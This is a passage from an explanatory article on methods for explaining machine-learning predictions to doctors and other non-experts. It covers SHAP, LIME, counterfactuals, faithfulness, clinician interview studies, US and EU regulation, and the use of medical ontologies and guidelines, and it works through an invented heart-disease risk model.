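# Explaining machine-learning predictions to doctors and other non-experts: methods, evidence and limits

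## What is an explanation of a prediction, and who is it for?

A machine-learning model is a program that a computer has fitted to past cases to make predictions about new ones. A prediction might be the chance that a patient has heart disease or that a borrower will repay a loan. The model's inputs, such as age or blood pressure, are called features. Some models are short enough to write on one line. Others, such as neural networks with millions of internal numbers, are too large for anyone to follow from input to output, and researchers call these black boxes. A doctor who gets "60% risk" from a black box knows the inputs and the prediction but not how the model got from one to the other.

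An explanation of a prediction answers the question of why the model made it. Christoph Molnar gives this definition in his chapter *Human-friendly Explanations*, which draws on research into how people explain things to one another. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation more technically as an account of how, or why, the system got from its input to its output. MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, already had an explanation component, but it ran on rules that people had written. For many current models, a second program produces the explanation by probing the model after it has made its prediction. This is called a post-hoc explanation, and Martens and colleagues note the irony of addressing one complicated technical layer by adding another.

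### A model small enough to check by hand

An invented model makes the methods easier to compare. It predicts a patient's risk of heart disease from four features, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and no medical standing whatever:

$$\text{log-odds} = -2.0 + 0.5 \times (\text{decades over age 40}) + 0.4 \times (\text{tens of mmHg over 120}) + 0.9 \text{ if a smoker} - 0.3 \times (\text{weekly hours of exercise})$$

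The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of zero mean a risk of 50%, positive log-odds mean a higher risk, and negative log-odds mean a lower one. The risk equals 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

The patient is 50 years old, has a blood pressure of 160, smokes, and exercises two hours a week. The sum is −2.0 + 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.4, which corresponds to a risk of about 60%. The whole formula is visible, so anyone can check an explanation of that 60% against it, which is rarely possible with real black-box models.

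### Three kinds of reader

Machine-learning experts build and repair the model, domain experts such as doctors or loan officers act on its output, and laypeople mostly live with the consequences. *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (2025) uses the same three groups. For the purposes of explanation, domain experts and laypeople are both non-experts, because neither group has training in machine learning. A cardiologist knows far more about hearts than the person who built the model, but may not know what log-odds are.

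The builder wants to know whether the model gives blood pressure the right weight for patients in general. The doctor wants to know whether to believe the 60% figure for this patient, and the patient wants to know what to do about it.

A full attribution, which lists every factor behind a prediction, suits an expert looking for faults in a model or someone legally required to report every factor. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cite a dataset in which patients' ID numbers happened to correlate heavily with the outcome, so a model could score well by using the ID. Nobody would easily spot this from the predictions alone, but a list of the features behind a few of them would reveal it. According to Molnar, most other people want one or two causes that explain why the model made this prediction rather than the one they expected.

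The format of an explanation matters as well as its length. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) matches developers with low-level numbers or interactive tools, clinicians and analysts with displays they can read quickly, and people affected by a decision with plain language or "what if" statements. Researchers disagree about how much detail laypeople can handle. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that laypeople might be comfortable with a small number of weighted features. Nine years later, Martens and colleagues used a very similar explanation, a list of feature weights given to a rejected loan applicant, as their example of an incoherent one.

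The three groups are only a rough guide. A new developer may need the overview that a senior one would skip, and a surgeon is a layperson when trying to understand why a bank turned down her mortgage application.

### Dividing a prediction among the features

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it moved a single prediction up or down. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the best-known kind, the SHAP value, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, reports that many people regard SHAP as the gold standard for explaining individual predictions.

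SHAP starts from the average prediction, which is the best guess for a patient we know nothing about, and divides the difference between that and the actual prediction among the features. For a model that adds its terms, and assuming the features are independent, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the population average. Suppose the average patient is 1.5 decades over 40, has a blood pressure of 130, and exercises three hours a week, and one patient in five smokes. The average log-odds are −2.0 + 0.75 + 0.4 + 0.18 − 0.9 = −1.57.

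| Feature | This patient | Average | Weight | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (decades over 40) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Blood pressure (tens of mmHg over 120) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | +1.20 |
| Smoking | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.72 |
| Exercise (hours a week) | 2 | 3 | −0.3 | +0.30 |

The four values sum to 1.97, and −1.57 + 1.97 = 0.4, which is the prediction.

The SHAP values for age and exercise may surprise readers because their signs are the opposite of those in the formula. Being 50 adds 0.5 to the score in the formula, but age has a negative SHAP value because the patient is five years younger than average. Exercise takes 0.6 off the score but has a positive SHAP value because two hours is less than the average of three. Both accounts of the model are correct, but the formula compares the patient with a 40-year-old who never exercises, while SHAP compares the patient with the average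 patient. A reader who does not know which comparison is being used will misread the numbers. Padmanabhan and colleagues add that the "average" patient may not resemble any typical clinical case. For example, the average patient in the table has a smoking value of 0.2, although each real patient is recorded as either a smoker or a non-smoker.

For most models the shares take more work. Lundberg and Lee picture someone learning the patient's features one at a time and recording how far each piece of news moves the expected prediction. If features interact or correlate, the amount depends on the order. Even the invented model shows this once one measures in percentages instead of log-odds. With the unknown features held at their averages, learning first that the patient smokes lifts the risk from about 17% to 30%, a gain of 13 points. Learning it last lifts the risk from 42% to 60%, a gain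 of 18. SHAP takes the average over all possible orders, which for a feature i among M features comes to

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here S ranges over every set of features other than i, f(S) is the expected prediction given only the features in S, and the fraction is the proportion of feature orders in which exactly those features come before i. The formula is the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive attribution meets all three of these conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, an absent feature's share is zero, and a feature's share never shrinks when its contribution grows in a revised model.

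The numbers are still hard to use at a bedside. For example, a SHAP value of +1.2 in log-odds for a patient's blood pressure means that the blood pressure multiplies the odds by about 3.3. Padmanabhan and colleagues computed SHAP values for a model trained on 1,189 heart-disease records. For one patient, the type of chest pain lowered the predicted probability by 0.15, while the slope of the ST segment, part of the heart's electrical trace, raised it by 0.14. A cardiologist can understand those terms, but the patient probably can't.

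LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, instead generates many variations on the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a short weighted sum, to the predictions, giving more weight to the variations closest to the real case. This simple model is the explanation. Near the invented patient, one fitted to the predicted risk would add about ten percentage points for every 10 mmHg of pressure. This describes the original model well near that patient, but at a pressure of 220 it would put the risk well over 100%, where the original model gives 94%. Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to match the model only near the case.

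### What would have had to be different

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have led the model to a different answer. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They wanted to help people act on a decision or contest it without having to understand the algorithm.

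For the invented patient, the log-odds must fall by 0.4 to reach zero, and lowering blood pressure by 10 mmHg reduces them by exactly that amount. With a blood pressure below 150 and everything else the same, the model would therefore have predicted a risk under 50%. Either more than three hours and twenty minutes of exercise a week or an age under 42 would also have brought the predicted risk below 50%. If the patient had been a non-smoker, the predicted risk would have been about 38%.

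To find such cases in a model that nobody can solve by hand, Wachter and colleagues search for an altered case x′ that satisfies

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises x′ when the model's prediction for it is far from the wanted answer y′, and the second penalises x′ for differing from the real case x. The search increases λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. The distance d can be defined in different ways. Wachter and colleagues divide each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies in the population, which tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only one or two features. They recommend offering several counterfactuals instead of only the nearest, because whether 10 mmHg is a smaller change than eighty minutes of weekly exercise is partly a matter of judgement, and some changes, such as returning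 to age 42, are impossible.

The first of these statements reflects a pattern the model learned from past patients, among whom higher pressure went with more heart disease. It does not mean that bringing the pressure below 150 will lower the risk. Some of the link may exist because pressure damages arteries. Some may exist because high pressure accompanies problems missing from the model's data, such as kidney trouble, which blood pressure tablets might not change. The weight of 0.4 would be the same in either case. Finding out what the tablets do takes trials, and those trials are the source of a doctor's confidence that treatment helps.

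Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that a counterfactual can be true of a model without being true of the world. They compare the model to a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. That person may indeed not have trusted them under another star sign, but this doesn't show that Capricorns are trustworthy. Padmanabhan and colleagues give a medical example, a pneumonia model described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015. The model had learned to give patients with asthma a lower risk of complications, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. "With asthma, the predicted risk would be lower" was a correct counterfactual for that model, but using it to decide which patients to send home could have killed people.

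People do confuse the two readings. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 laypeople to advise a fictional friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors, from an advanced degree to an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. A second heard that an AI system had used these factors to predict a salary below £30,000. A third also read a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant. The counterfactuals changed what people believed about causes. The third group was more willing than the others to recommend that Tom act on the factors, though it rated them no better as predictors than the second group did.

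Tešić and Hahn found the same effect in a second experiment, with 271 people, and also tested a remedy. Telling participants that AI systems learn correlations, which need not be causes, brought their recommendations back down to the level of the group that saw only the prediction. The effect in the first experiment was fairly small, and the participants had no personal stake in Tom's plant. Doctors who know the pharmacology may be harder to mislead, but Tešić and Hahn did not test them.

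### Explaining a prediction and justifying it

A doctor who knows how the model reached 60% still doesn't know whether to believe it. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, argue that explaining a conclusion used to justify it as well. In a system of hand-written rules, the user could read the rules behind a conclusion and judge them. One of MYCIN's rules was that if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*, and a microbiologist can agree or disagree with that. A doctor can't judge a weight of 0.4 per 10 mmHg in the same way. The model uses that weight because it fitted the data, and learning the number gives the doctor no more reason to accept the prediction. Biran and McKeown therefore built a program that writes about the evidence for a prediction instead of how the model works.

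A justification gives reasons for thinking a decision or prediction is a good one, and it may or may not describe how the system arrived at it. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes this definition from a survey of the field as typical of AI researchers. Suppose the invented model's record showed that about six in ten of the patients it gave a risk near 60% did have heart disease. That would be a decent reason to believe the figure, but it would not show how the model used age, blood pressure or smoking.

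Martens and colleagues illustrate the same gap with two questions about a loan: "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". The first is about the system and the second is about the applicant. The system's workings may not answer the second, because a model can predict well from stand-ins for the real causes. According to *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), someone who asks "why?" after a rejection wants reasons that would justify it, and a causal account of the computation will not satisfy them. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) makes a similar argument about European consumer credit rules. It argues that lenders should not simply pass technical explanations on to customers, and that a person has to put the results into a form the customer can act on.

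### Faithful and plausible explanations

If an explanation doesn't have to describe the model's computation, it can end up having nothing to do with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers had often confused. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people.

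Most doctors would accept the statement "The risk is high because blood pressure and cholesterol are raised" about the invented patient, but it is wrong because cholesterol is not in the formula. "The patient's age lowered the prediction" sounds odd for a 50-year-old smoker, but it is a correct reading of the SHAP value. Anyone with the formula can tell which statement is correct, but a doctor without it would very likely pick the wrong one.

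Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that readers cannot judge faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Asking doctors to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility, and so, less obviously, does testing whether explanations help them decide. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, even though every highlight gave a false account of the model. This argument about faithfulness seems right, though a hospital that cared only about decisions might be content with such a system.

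Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg see a particular risk in programs that learn to write explanations from human-written examples, because such training rewards text that sounds like a good explanation, whether or not it describes the model's reasoning.

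Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that an explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it must differ from the model on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and cases. Researchers have not settled how to measure this. They cannot inspect the model's reasoning directly, so each test relies on a proxy with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that the results can vary between tasks and models.

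## What do doctors need from an explanation that machine-learning experts do not?

The builder of the invented heart-disease model and the doctor who uses it could want different things from the same faithful explanation. The builder looks for faults across thousands of patients, may take weeks to do so, and can change the model. The doctor has a few minutes to decide about one patient, can't change the model, and must answer for the decision.

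### One prediction, two sets of questions

Suppose the hospital's software stores a blank exercise field as zero hours, which gives exercise a SHAP value of +0.9, more than the +0.72 for smoking. A model builder who plots the SHAP values for exercise across several thousand patients will see an unusual cluster at exactly +0.9 and look for the cause. A doctor doesn't see that plot, but can catch the error in a single patient by reading "exercise: 0 hours" about someone who arrived by bicycle. For that, the explanation has to show the value the model used as well as the size of its effect.

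The builder might ask whether six in ten patients given a 60% risk really have heart disease, whether the model does worse for women or for people over 80, and whether the weight on blood pressure is right for patients who already take tablets for it. The doctor seeing the patient with the 60% risk is more likely to ask whether the blood pressure of 160 was a single reading at the end of a rushed appointment. If a second reading came out at 140, the log-odds would fall from 0.4 to −0.4 and the risk from 60% to about 40%. The attribution is useful here because blood pressure has the largest SHAP value of the four features, which makes it the number to check first. It is less useful for the doctor's other questions, such as whether the pressure has been rising, whether the model learned from patients like this one, whether a risk of 60% calls for different treatment from a risk of 40%, and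 what to say to the patient or to a colleague who disagrees.

Doctors may also divide up a case differently from the model. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2023), in *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems*, describe a model that uses 25 features to estimate whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The usual bar chart ranks all 25 features. They argue that a clinician would instead ask whether the blood's acid-base balance is right, whether the patient is getting enough oxygen and whether the circulation is stable, and that each question draws on several features. They cite older research in which radiologists relied on two to six cues and pathologists on one to four, and in which irrelevant information made experts' decisions worse. The model's developers still need to see all 25 features, because a fault could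 be in any of them.

Jia and colleagues suggest adding up the bars within each clinical group. However, two large effects in opposite directions then cancel out, making the group look unimportant. The researchers had not yet tested the idea on clinicians, so the argument for it still rests on psychology.

### What clinicians ask for

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) were among the first to ask doctors about explanations before a hospital had installed the model. They interviewed ten doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care doctors imagined an alarm predicting cardiac arrest within minutes in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency doctors imagined a high urgency score for a patient who looked well.

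The doctors saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which features led to the alarm so they could compare these with their own judgement and decide whether to go back to the bedside, order a test or intervene. They also wanted to know how certain the prediction was and what information the model left out, such as part of the patient's history. They would accept a model that was sometimes wrong if they could see why. They liked the idea of seeing similar past patients when working out a diagnosis, but not when they had only minutes.

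Tonekaboni and colleagues add that a feature can strongly influence a model's prediction but be of no use to the doctor. If the next step is the same at every age, highlighting the patient's age wastes the doctor's time. But a developer who left age out of a description of the model would be hiding part of how it works.

This evidence is limited because it comes from ten volunteers at one hospital, most of whom already knew about machine learning in medicine, and they were reacting to imaginary software. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed participants a prototype. They interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a model that uses seven blood values to predict a sudden worsening of heart failure. Each participant saw one patient's prediction explained in three ways: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals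 and an if-then rule. Twelve of the fifteen ranked the SHAP chart first, and ten put the rule last.

Participants liked the chart because they could take it in at a glance, but seven had trouble with it at first, for instance with the axis labels and units. One cardiologist with 25 years' experience said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A short explanation cleared this up. The counterfactual table caused a more serious misunderstanding. Six participants initially read its rows as the same patient at successive times, so they mistook hypothetical cases for a forecast.

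Participants also asked for normal ranges on the chart. These would address a weakness of SHAP, which compares the patient with an average patient rather than a healthy one. Suppose the builders had trained the invented model at a hypertension clinic where the average blood pressure was 150. A reading of 145 would get a SHAP value of −0.2 and a bar pointing towards lower risk, although any cardiologist would call 145 high. A line marking the normal range would show the doctor that the reading is low only compared with the clinic's average.

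Doctors also asked to see changes over time. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little alone, but that a tenfold rise would be a reason to call the patient immediately. The invented model gives the same 60% whether the patient's blood pressure rose from 130 to 160 or fell from 190 to 160. Because the model never received the trend, a faithful explanation can't include it. The software could show past readings next to the explanation, which would probably help, but they would be information about the patient, not the prediction.

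In the interviews, medical knowledge also seemed to protect some doctors from taking counterfactuals as advice, a question that Tešić and Hahn's experiments with laypeople had left open. One cardiologist objected that a suggested sodium level of 155 would be incompatible with life, and warned that a colleague who saw the risk fall as haemoglobin rose might wrongly order a transfusion. Another, with 30 years' experience, took the same table as a guide to which treatments would lower the patient's risk.

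Haas and colleagues recorded these preferences but did not test whether anyone understood the model better or made better decisions. Ten participants remarked that the SHAP chart agreed with their own clinical view, which makes the chart plausible but doesn't show that it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Nine thought the chart indicated how accurate the prediction was, but SHAP values add up to the model's prediction whether it is right or wrong.

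### Where regulators and clinicians differ

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical software as well as drugs, brought together a group of clinicians, regulators and data scientists to discuss explanations. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on the group's four workshops. Its members examined three models that predicted heart attacks from the records of 10,000 synthetic patients. One was a logistic regression, which has the same form as the invented model. The others were a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network.

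The regulators wanted to know how each model behaved across all patients. They asked which features mattered most overall, which groups of patients the model worked poorly for, and whether a simpler model would do as well. They had little interest in how a model reached any one prediction, so long as clinicians could use such explanations safely. The clinicians found explanations of single predictions valuable, but were content to leave the model's inner workings to others. They also wanted a short briefing on the data and medical knowledge behind the system, good overall performance, and regulatory approval.

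In this respect, a regulator's job is closer to a model builder's than to a doctor's. For example, Alattal and colleagues found that age was the most important feature in the random forest and the second most important in the neural network, but was not in the top five in the logistic regression, where living in the North East of England came fifth. They used a different measure of importance for each model, so some of the differences may come from the measures. The regulators took such differences as a reason to compare several models before choosing one, but a doctor with one approved model and one patient can't use this information.

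Leaving the checks on the model to regulators doesn't protect the doctor from a single bad prediction, though it seems sensible. The group looked at a patient whom the neural network had classed as high-risk with 97% confidence, although the patient's record contained no heart attack. The LIME explanation cited an age over 75, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease, a past stroke and a high weight, all of which are sound medical reasons for concern. Neither the explanation nor the confidence figure, which the Toronto doctors had asked for, would have shown a doctor that the prediction was wrong.

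Alattal and colleagues then ran a pilot with eight other clinicians and ten synthetic patients. The clinicians made their own diagnosis first and then saw the model's prediction, its confidence and the explanations. All eight said that the explanations made them more confident. They initially disagreed with the model about six patients, and changed their diagnoses to match the model's for five of them. Accuracy rose overall, but in one case they adopted the model's wrong diagnosis, which the regulators saw as a sign of over-reliance. Regulators can therefore see a risk in the added confidence that clinicians welcome. Because the clinicians received the prediction and the explanations together, the pilot can't show which of the two changed their minds.

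In the pilot, the model and most of the clinicians also relied on different evidence for two patients. The model correctly classed both as low-risk, mainly because they had no history of angina. Six of the eight clinicians judged them to be high-risk because of their slightly raised cholesterol and erectile dysfunction. An explanation that listed only the patients' abnormal findings would leave out the model's main reason.

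### Seven ways to present the same prediction

Clinicians in these studies often objected to how an explanation was presented, not to the calculation behind it. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested presentation more directly. The system reads transcripts of psychiatric interviews and predicts whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. It computes SHAP values for the words in summaries of the interview, and the team presented the results in seven formats. The two standard formats were a bar chart of the most influential words and the text with influential words in colour. The other five, developed with clinicians, included a bar chart that combined the values by symptom, the sentences that contributed most to the prediction, and short narratives about a symptom with a quotation from the patient.

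Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants rated how interpretable each format was. Only five also answered questions about whether the format matched how they understood symptoms and whether it was clinically intuitive.

| Format | Interpretable (28 raters, scale 1–5) | Matches own reasoning (5 raters, scale 1–7) | Clinically intuitive (5 raters, scale 1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
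| Bar chart of words | 2.18 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Coloured words in the text | 2.50 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Selected sentences | 4.25 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| One narrative | 4.08 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Symptom chart and one narrative | 4.32 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

The 28 ratings show that these clinicians disliked the two word-level formats, since all four formats with sentences or narratives scored significantly higher than both. The differences among those four were not significant, so the ratings don't show which is best. The five-person ratings are even weaker evidence about the order at the top. If one person had changed a rating by a single point, the average would have moved by 0.2, which is the whole gap between one narrative and several on the question about reasoning. The four-point gap between the word chart and the best formats,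 on a seven-point scale, is harder to attribute to one person's taste, but it still describes only five people.

It is also unclear what the ratings measure. The sample narrative in *CHiRPE* describes a person with intrusive thoughts about past problems and intense guilt at least once a week, and it ends with the person's own words. It never mentions the model. The SHAP values only determine which symptom the narrative covers, so the raters may have been giving high ratings to a good summary of the patient. In Biran and McKeown's terms, the narrative is closer to a justification than to an explanation of the computation. A psychiatrist can at least check such a summary against the interview, which is worth doing because a language model wrote the narratives and an automated check flagged nearly 7% of their statements as contradicted.

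### Do current explanations suit developers better than users?

Jia and colleagues write that many current explanations reflect what machine-learning researchers think a good explanation is, and there is some evidence for this. In the MHRA workshops, the data scientists found LIME charts simple, while the clinicians found them hard to interpret and too slow for a busy clinic. Fong and colleagues' raters marked down word-level charts, which are a standard way to display SHAP values for text. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 heart studies that used explanation methods. Almost half of the studies did not evaluate the explanations, and only 11% used feedback from health professionals.

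However, most of the German cardiovascular staff preferred a standard SHAP chart to the alternatives, and few asked for details of what the values meant. Haas and colleagues also describe two earlier studies, with ten and eleven clinicians, in which SHAP was again the favourite. These results suggest that SHAP charts don't suit only developers.

 

The contents of the charts help reconcile these results. SHAP charts of blood values and of single words come from the same kind of calculation, but cardiologists read potassium and creatinine levels every day, while psychiatrists don't diagnose from isolated words. Preparation probably matters too. Clinicians in the MHRA pilot had a brief introduction to the charts, and Alattal and colleagues credit that introduction for the clinicians' satisfaction with them. The claim therefore seems right about standard displays whose features mean little to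 the reader, but weaker about the methods themselves. Its other half, that the explanations serve developers well, has less support here, because the finding that data scientists consider a chart simple does not show that they can use it to find faults.

Clinicians may not need to choose one format. Eight of the fifteen people Haas and colleagues interviewed wanted a combination, and one suggested showing the SHAP chart by default and the counterfactuals when the user clicks for them.

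### What the law requires

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a professional can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. One is that the software is intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued non-binding guidance on such software on 29 January 2026. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers provide, among other things, plain-language accounts of the inputs, of how they built and tested the algorithm, and of the patients whose data they used. It also recommends telling the professional about missing or unexpected data for the individual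 patient, which would cover the blank exercise field. The guidance does not prescribe SHAP values or any other particular method.

The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions can't meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. The cardiac-arrest alarm that the Toronto doctors imagined would therefore be a device, however good its explanation. One of the FDA's examples, software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, is close to the invented model. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if it meets the other criteria, but would if the software predicted an event within the next 24 hours. Software that makes recommendations to patients instead of professionals is a device in any case.

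Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for "deployers" to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, which will often be a hospital rather than the individual doctor. The article calls for an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" but does not name a form of explanation. These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 amended the Act, and the start date for AI in medical devices has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's note *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

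## What background knowledge do these explanations rely on?

The invented patient's blood pressure has a SHAP value of +1.2, and the calculation would give the same value if the column were labelled only "x2". But clinicians ask for normal ranges, trends and next steps. The SHAP formula contains none of these, so an explanation that includes them has to draw on other sources.

### What each source adds to "pressure +1.2"

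These explanations rely mainly on what the features mean in the real world, reference facts such as definitions and normal ranges, structured medical knowledge, and what the reader already knows.

Structured medical knowledge takes several forms. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations from an expert body, usually with a grade for the strength of the evidence. An ontology lists a field's concepts and the relations between them in a form that a computer can process. For example, SNOMED CT, a large ontology of clinical terms, classes essential hypertension as a kind of hypertensive disorder, which is a kind of cardiovascular disorder. A causal pathway describes how one thing leads to another in the body.

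| Source | What it could add for the invented patient |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the feature | "Pressure" is systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure in the arteries at each heartbeat, in mmHg |
| Reference fact | A reading of 160 is high, since many guidelines define hypertension as 140 or more |
| Guideline | Repeat the measurement before diagnosing hypertension |
| Ontology | Hypertension is a cardiovascular disorder, like heart failure |
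| Causal pathway | Years of high pressure damage the artery walls |
| Reader's own knowledge | This patient's pressure is always higher in the clinic than at home |

The model used none of this. It used the number 160, its weight for that column and nothing else about blood pressure.

Reference facts can depend on who supplies them. American guidelines define hypertension as a systolic blood pressure of 130 or more, but some other guidelines set a higher threshold, so a program could describe a reading of 135 as high or normal depending on which guideline its builder chose. Definitions also depend on their source, and some programs take theirs from Wikipedia.

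How much an explanation matters may depend on what the reader already knows, and a program usually has no access to that. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) describes a senior endocrinologist who judged a few patients' risk from their clinical notes and then read an LLM's explanations of its own predictions. Some of the explanations sounded plausible but relied on weak signals. The endocrinologist kept the original judgement every time, but a patient reading the same explanations would not have had one.

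### Answering a doctor's questions about a prediction

Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023), in *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, give the fullest account of how to add background knowledge to explanations. They define a contextual explanation as one containing information about the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the user. In their system, this information is about the patient, the predicted risk, or the features that a post-hoc explanation highlights.

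One explanation system was developed on patients newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. A neural network predicts whether a patient will develop chronic kidney disease within 360 days, and SHAP ranks the features by how much they contributed to the prediction. The system then answers five types of question, mainly for primary-care doctors with few years of experience.

| Example question | Where the answer comes from |
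|---|---|
| What is the patient's HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months)? | Patient's record |
| How does the predicted risk compare with that of other patients? | Prediction and population figures |
| What can be done about a diagnosis that raised the risk? | SHAP values and diabetes guideline |
| What does the guideline recommend about a drug the patient takes? | Patient's record and diabetes guideline |
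| What should happen if HbA1c is above 10%? | Patient's record and diabetes guideline |

If SHAP ranks essential hypertension among the most important features, a template turns this into the question "What can be done for patients with essential hypertension?" BERT, a language model older than today's chatbots, then searches 2,379 sentences from the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guideline for an answer. Here it selects existing passages instead of writing new ones. The doctor sees the selected passage and its source on the same screen as the risk and the SHAP chart.

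BERT alone often returned passages that had little to do with the question, so Chari and colleagues used the SNOMED CT ontology to filter or reorder them. The program identifies the diseases in the question and in each passage, then counts the steps between them in the ontology. It treats advice about a broad disease group as applying to the diseases within it, so advice on hypertensive disorders would count as relevant to essential hypertension.

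The extra knowledge helped a little. On 71 questions about diagnoses, BERT's first choice was relevant about 47% of the time with or without it, but the relevant share of its top five choices rose from 38% to 42%. On six questions about diabetes drugs, which the guideline mentions by name, the first choice was relevant about 90% of the time. A current LLM would probably search better, but a diabetes guideline has little advice to find on many of the other diagnoses in these patients' records.

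Four clinicians tried the system individually, each reviewing three patients. All of them saw value in connecting the predicted risk to the patient's other conditions and to the guideline. Their questions also revealed gaps. One asked how a skull fracture raises the risk of kidney disease. Hospitals may test the kidneys of people who come in with fractures, or the model may have learned a coincidence. A guideline can't settle this because it covers accepted medicine, not patterns peculiar to one dataset. A lack of background knowledge that fits a feature is a useful warning, which readers would miss if the program always produced an explanation.

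Another clinician asked how haemorrhoids were linked to the circulatory system. The classification puts them there because they are swollen veins. An ontology's "is a kind of" relation can sort 20 diagnoses into a few familiar groups, but it doesn't show that any diagnosis in a group causes kidney disease.

An earlier version of the system, described in *Leveraging Clinical Context for User-Centered Explainability* (Chari, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), has a larger problem, because its answers use information that the prediction model never received. The model's only inputs were past diagnoses, age group and sex. But one answer recommends considering early insulin when HbA1c is above 10%, and another discusses a class of diabetes drugs, citing the patient's predicted risk of 0.83. That prediction would have been the same if the patient's HbA1c had been 7%.

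The model also predicted kidney disease poorly. Given one patient who went on to develop the disease and one who did not, it would rank the first as higher risk about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only about one in seven of the patients it flagged developed the disease within the year. The advice about insulin would have been just as sound beside a random risk figure. Chari and colleagues deliberately chose knowledge from outside the model, which suits their aim of helping doctors decide on treatment but is not evidence that the prediction is right.

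### NEURON: from SHAP values to a written narrative

*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) combines all the written sources into one text. Its system uses records from an American intensive-care database to predict whether a patient with acute heart failure will die in hospital, and produces the explanation in five steps.

1. SHAP gives a value to each of the model's inputs, which include 18 clinical features such as age, blood pressure and urine output in the first 24 hours of intensive care.
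2. A program ranks the features by the size of their SHAP values and uses the signs to record whether each one raised or lowered the predicted risk.
3. The program compares the patient's measurements with a table of thresholds from published studies. For example, the table counts blood oxygen of 91% or less as abnormal.
4. A search retrieves SNOMED CT entries that match the patient's diagnosis codes, and passages from the clinical notes of the same stay.
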